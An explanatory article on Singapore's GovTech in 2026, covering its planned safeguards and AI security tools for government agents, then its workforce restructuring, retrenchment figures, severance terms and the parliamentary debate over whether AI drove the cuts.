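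Agents need different safeguards from chatbots because they can act. An agent can do harm by e-mailing the wrong person, even if a filter finds nothing offensive in the message. In the June 2026 interview, Goh described AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools that GovTech was developing to give every public officer a secure AI assistant. It would include a registry of who owns each agent and what it does. GovTech could also stop agents from deleting files or e-mailing people outside government, and limit how many people they write to at once. The Star reported that these limits would stay in place when an agency switched to another company's AI model. Some officers were already testing the tools, and GovTech planned a wider release later in 2026.

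Goh also wants to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The government has more than 2,000 digital systems, and a penetration test of one can take a couple of months. "If you 'pen test' yearly, you are only secure once a year," he said. GovTech started using automated testing tools in January 2026 and was developing AI agents that work like experienced human testers. Continuous testing would find flaws sooner, but it would make systems safer only if their owners could also fix the flaws faster.

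GovTech uses AI to review code whenever a developer proposes a change, and since October 2025 it has also used AI to look for unusual network traffic. Internal tests had revealed gaps in detection at its central security operations centre, which now regularly simulates attacks on government networks to check whether its alarms go off. Goh said GovTech was also exploring with companies whether AI agents could investigate every alert in depth, because staff currently have to choose a few to investigate.

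## The restructuring of GovTech's workforce in 2026

On 15 July 2026 GovTech announced that it was retrenching 93 people, the first of three rounds of cuts planned over two years. It had about 3,900 staff, including contract workers, according to Marketing-Interactive. Large retrenchments are rare in Singapore's public service, and eight MPs filed questions about this one for Parliament's August sitting.

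### From project delivery to product ownership

In project delivery, an agency decides what a system should do, writes the requirements into a contract and hires a vendor to build it. Project managers keep the work on schedule, and vendor managers check that the company delivers what it promised. The project ends once the system is running, and later changes may need a new contract. In a letter to staff that GovTech also sent to the media, its chairman, Chng Kai Fong, accepted that this works well when an agency can specify its goals in advance, but argued that critical systems now have to change too quickly for that.

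Under product ownership, a GovTech team looks after a service for as long as people use it. A product manager decides what to improve next, designers study how people use the service, and engineers write, run and fix the code. Chng's examples were the digital identity Singpass, the school communication app Parents Gateway and the household voucher scheme CDC Vouchers. GovTech's own engineers take over work that vendors used to do under contract, so the agency needs more engineers and fewer people to supervise contracts. It also needs staff who know enough engineering to judge whether to build a system or buy it.

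Vendors will keep part of the work. Lau told Parliament on 4 August that some of GovTech's messages might have given the impression that it would stop using vendors, and she promised to be clearer in later phases (AsiaOne, *GovTech layoffs*, 2026). Companies were involved in more than 80 per cent of government systems when Goh addressed vendors in 2024, so GovTech will need some vendor managers for years.

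The change had begun before the cuts. Chng wrote that GovTech had set up product development offices across the groups of ministries it serves and was modernising more than 50 systems.

### The first two phases

The first phase covered one central GovTech function and six forward deployed teams, GovTech units that work inside other agencies. Chng expected the remaining phases to cover the rest of these teams. GovTech announced the results of the second phase on 22 October. Koh (2026) reported in *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs* that the 38 jobs cut in this phase were mainly in traditional project delivery.

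| | Phase one (July) | Phase two (October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers reviewed | 305 | 250 | 555 |
| Kept in a current or similar role | 102 | 106 | 208 |
| Retraining for a new role | 110 | 106 | 216 |
| Retrenched | 93 | 38 | 131 |
| Share retrenched | 30% | 15% | 24% |

The share of officers whom GovTech retrenched halved between the phases. GovTech may have found more ways to keep people, or the second group of teams may have had more of the skills it wanted. The retrenchment figures could still rise, because the 106 officers in the second phase's retraining group are only "eligible" for conversion, and apprentices have to go through an assessment before they move to a new role.

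GovTech told staff in September that the final phase would come in mid-2027, according to AsiaOne's *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second phase of layoffs* (2026). If GovTech keeps to that date, it will have announced all the cuts in about one year instead of two.

### What the 7 to 9 per cent counts

GovTech expects the restructuring to affect 7 to 9 per cent of its 3,900-person workforce, or 273 to 351 people. Reports differ on what "affect" means. Tabla's *GovTech retrenches 93 staff* (2026), a reprint of a Straits Times article, refers to affected roles. CNA's *GovTech cuts 93 jobs in ‘first phase’ of transition* (2026) reports that GovTech would let go of that share of its workforce, or about 300 workers.

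The figures from the first two phases favour CNA's reading that the target counts people who lose their jobs. The target can't cover everyone reviewed, because GovTech has already reviewed 555 people. It could in theory cover everyone who must either leave or retrain, but that group already numbers 347, almost the maximum, and one phase remains.

On that reading, 142 to 220 retrenchments remain for the third phase, more than in the first two combined. To reach that range, GovTech would have to review roughly 470 to 720 people if it retrenched them at the first phase's rate, or 930 to 1,450 at the second's, so it may well finish below its estimate.

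Chng expects GovTech to employ more people after the restructuring than before, even if it meets the target, because it is hiring at the same time. The Straits Times found about 290 GovTech vacancies on the government's jobs site on the day of the announcement and about 270 in October.

Lau said that contract staff in project and vendor management were also likely to be affected, according to HSEU's *In Parliament* (2026), a trade union's summary of the sitting. If GovTech lets some of their contracts run out, those workers will lose their jobs but may not appear in the retrenchment figures.

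### Who made the decisions

Chng signed the letter to staff and took responsibility in it: "The GovTech leadership team and I made these decisions." Goh is part of that team as chief executive, but the letter does not describe his individual role in the decisions.

Goh publicly defended the restructuring, arguing that digital services were growing in scale and complexity, so GovTech had to get better at building, running and improving the products it owns. He added that the public and other agencies expected more secure and reliable services, which the restructuring would help GovTech provide. He also promised to support every officer through the transition. Tan (2026) published these remarks for the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) in *GovTech to cut 93 roles in restructuring exercise*. Chng said in his letter that he and Goh would take questions from all staff together the next day.

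MDDI (2026) said in a parliamentary reply on 4 August that GovTech had consulted the ministry about the plan and that the ministry supported it. This is weak evidence of an independent check, because Chng is also the ministry's Permanent Secretary. Lau, who defended the cuts in Parliament, had said in May that she was among the leaders who agreed on GovTech's new direction.

### How GovTech chose who would leave

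GovTech first worked out which jobs it would need in future. It then assessed each officer's competencies, knowledge of the field, fit with the available jobs and readiness to do them. It consulted technology leaders in the agencies where officers worked, but made the final decisions centrally.

GovTech assessed whether each officer had a credible fit with a specific future role. Chng wrote that this was not a performance ranking and that some of the people leaving had done well in jobs GovTech would need fewer of. GovTech did not want to put people through months of retraining with no real chance of a job at the end. Two good vendor managers could therefore get different results if GovTech judged one to be readier for other work.

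Patrick Tay, a labour MP, asked about the age and length of service of those affected. Officers in their forties made up 42 per cent of both the 93 who were leaving and the 305 under review, so Lau concluded that this group was not over-represented. The comparison does not cover older officers. According to People Matters' *GovTech retrenchment*, about 30 per cent of the 93 were over 50, but AsiaOne gave that figure for all the affected workers. Without separate figures for the 93 and the 305, outsiders can't tell whether GovTech retrenched older officers at a higher rate.

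The officers leaving had served a median of 5.4 years, compared with 6.0 years for those on retraining paths, so GovTech was not mainly removing its longest-serving staff. Two thirds of the affected officers were individual contributors and one third led teams.

### Severance and the search for work

Retrenched officers receive a month's salary for each year of service, up to 25 years, plus an ex-gratia payment (one their contract doesn't require) of three months' salary. An officer with the median 5.4 years of service would get a little over eight months' salary if part-years count. GovTech also pays salary and benefits during a six-week handover and notice period, and pays extra to officers it asks to stay longer to finish a handover or run a critical system.

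The Amalgamated Union of Statutory Board Employees, which represents GovTech's workers, learned of the plans early. Its collective agreement already provided the payment for each year of service. The union negotiated the three extra months, a pro-rated performance bonus and six months of paid membership for its members. It also pressed for retraining and redeployment as alternatives to retrenchment. NTUC's employment institute sent career coaches to GovTech, and nearly 30 companies offered more than 300 technology vacancies.

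The government offered the first 93 officers its Special Resignation Scheme, which compensates public officers when their jobs are cut and the government can't find them new ones. Chan Chun Sing (2026), the minister in charge of the public service, told Parliament in *Data on Special Resignation Scheme* that 130 officers had left through the scheme in five years. By comparison, GovTech retrenched 131 people in just over three months. Chan added that the public service considers ex-gratia payments only in exceptional circumstances, so GovTech's officers got better terms than usual. Those who soon return to a public job may have to repay part of the money, which could discourage some from applying to other agencies.

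Lau promised to track every retrenched officer's job search. The ministry reported the first results in a parliamentary reply on 3 November, which EconoTimes' *Wong Seeks Wider Government Tech Role as 36 GovTech Officers Leave* (2026) summarised. Of the first 93 officers, 36 had left in August and 57 were still working on their projects. By 30 October, 11 of the 36 had found jobs, 14 were getting coaching or help with applications or interviews, and 11 had not used the support, for reasons such as career breaks or other plans.

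Fewer than a third of the leavers had therefore found work after two to three months. If the 11 who didn't use the support were not looking for work, the share among the rest was 44 per cent. Both figures cover a small group early in its search and exclude everyone from the second phase.

Three and a half months after the announcement, most of the first group, 57 people, were still at GovTech. Lau had told Parliament in August that a long wait to leave caused anxiety for officers and their teams, and that GovTech would try to shorten it in later phases. Some may have preferred the wait because they were still earning a salary, and Lau said that some officers wanted to finish handing over their work before they looked for another job.

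### Objections in Parliament

Kenneth Goh, an MP, asked whether GovTech could have spread the retrenchments over a longer period. The ministry answered that two years gave officers time to adjust. GovTech had already tried a slower approach for several years, hiring people with different skills as others left, but its workforce had not changed enough. Chng had written in his letter that GovTech could have relied mainly on people leaving voluntarily, but that each year of delay would leave critical systems older.

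Sharael Taha asked whether the ministry had foreseen the change and ordered retraining in time. The ministry replied that GovTech had anticipated it and invested heavily in pilots and apprenticeships, but that there were limits to how many people it could retrain and how quickly. The ministry gave no figures for the earlier retraining, so Parliament could not judge whether GovTech could have done more before it cut jobs.

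Other MPs asked why GovTech was dismissing people while it had vacancies. Andre Low asked how many of the 93 had been interviewed for and offered vacant roles, and whether GovTech had to exhaust redeployment before it hired outsiders for similar work. The ministry replied that GovTech had retrained and redeployed officers before considering outside recruitment "where there was a suitable pathway". That condition leaves the decision with GovTech. The reply did not include the numbers Low had requested.

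Louis Chua asked why officers could not move to other agencies. Lau said GovTech could not arrange this alone because the hiring agencies run their own interviews and assessments. When Dennis Tan of the Workers' Party asked what skills the retrenched officers lacked, Lau pointed to the pace and scale of the change and said GovTech also wanted to let officers consider whether they wanted the new roles. In her main reply to the MPs, she said that project and vendor managers in general have useful experience but need to learn agile delivery (building software in short cycles), user-centred design, cybersecurity, and data and cloud technology. These gaps are substantial for someone who wants an engineering job but smaller for a project manager who wants to become a product manager. The vacancies included both kinds of job, so the MPs had good reason to ask for numbers.

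The ministry will judge the restructuring by how well GovTech supports the affected officers, whether it gains the skills it needs and whether its digital services improve. The ministry set no numerical targets for these criteria.

### Whether AI drove the cuts

GovTech denied that AI or cost-cutting was behind the restructuring. Chng wrote that the shift "began years before the current AI wave". Much of the evidence supports this. GovTech had been changing the mix of its staff for several years, and it is cutting jobs because it wants to do more work itself. It is also hiring software engineers, although writing code is one of the things AI does best. The cuts started with vendor managers, and GovTech expects its total staff to grow, which would be unlikely if it mainly wanted to replace people with AI.

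The official reasons for the speed of the change are harder to separate from AI. Lau told Parliament that technology was changing fast and that GovTech's services would suffer if it fell behind. *GovTech restructuring not part of a broad-based exercise across public service* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Public Service Division cited rapid advances in technology and new ways of developing digital products. Neither named AI, but it is probably the biggest recent change in how people develop software. AI coding tools also let a small team do work that might once have required a vendor, which makes product ownership more practical. GovTech has not given this as a reason, though Goh has encouraged public officers to build prototypes with AI.

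Prime Minister Lawrence Wong more openly linked GovTech's need to renew itself to fast-moving technology, including AI, at the agency's anniversary dinner on 5 November. He also said that when policymakers bring in technologists only after settling a policy, the technologists have to turn complicated rules and exceptions into systems that are hard to build and maintain. Wong wanted technical experts throughout the public service, with GovTech working on the most complex problems. He promised continued support for the officers GovTech had retrenched.

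GovTech's denial is therefore a convincing explanation of why it chose product ownership and which jobs it cut, but less so of why it could no longer wait for people to leave on their own.
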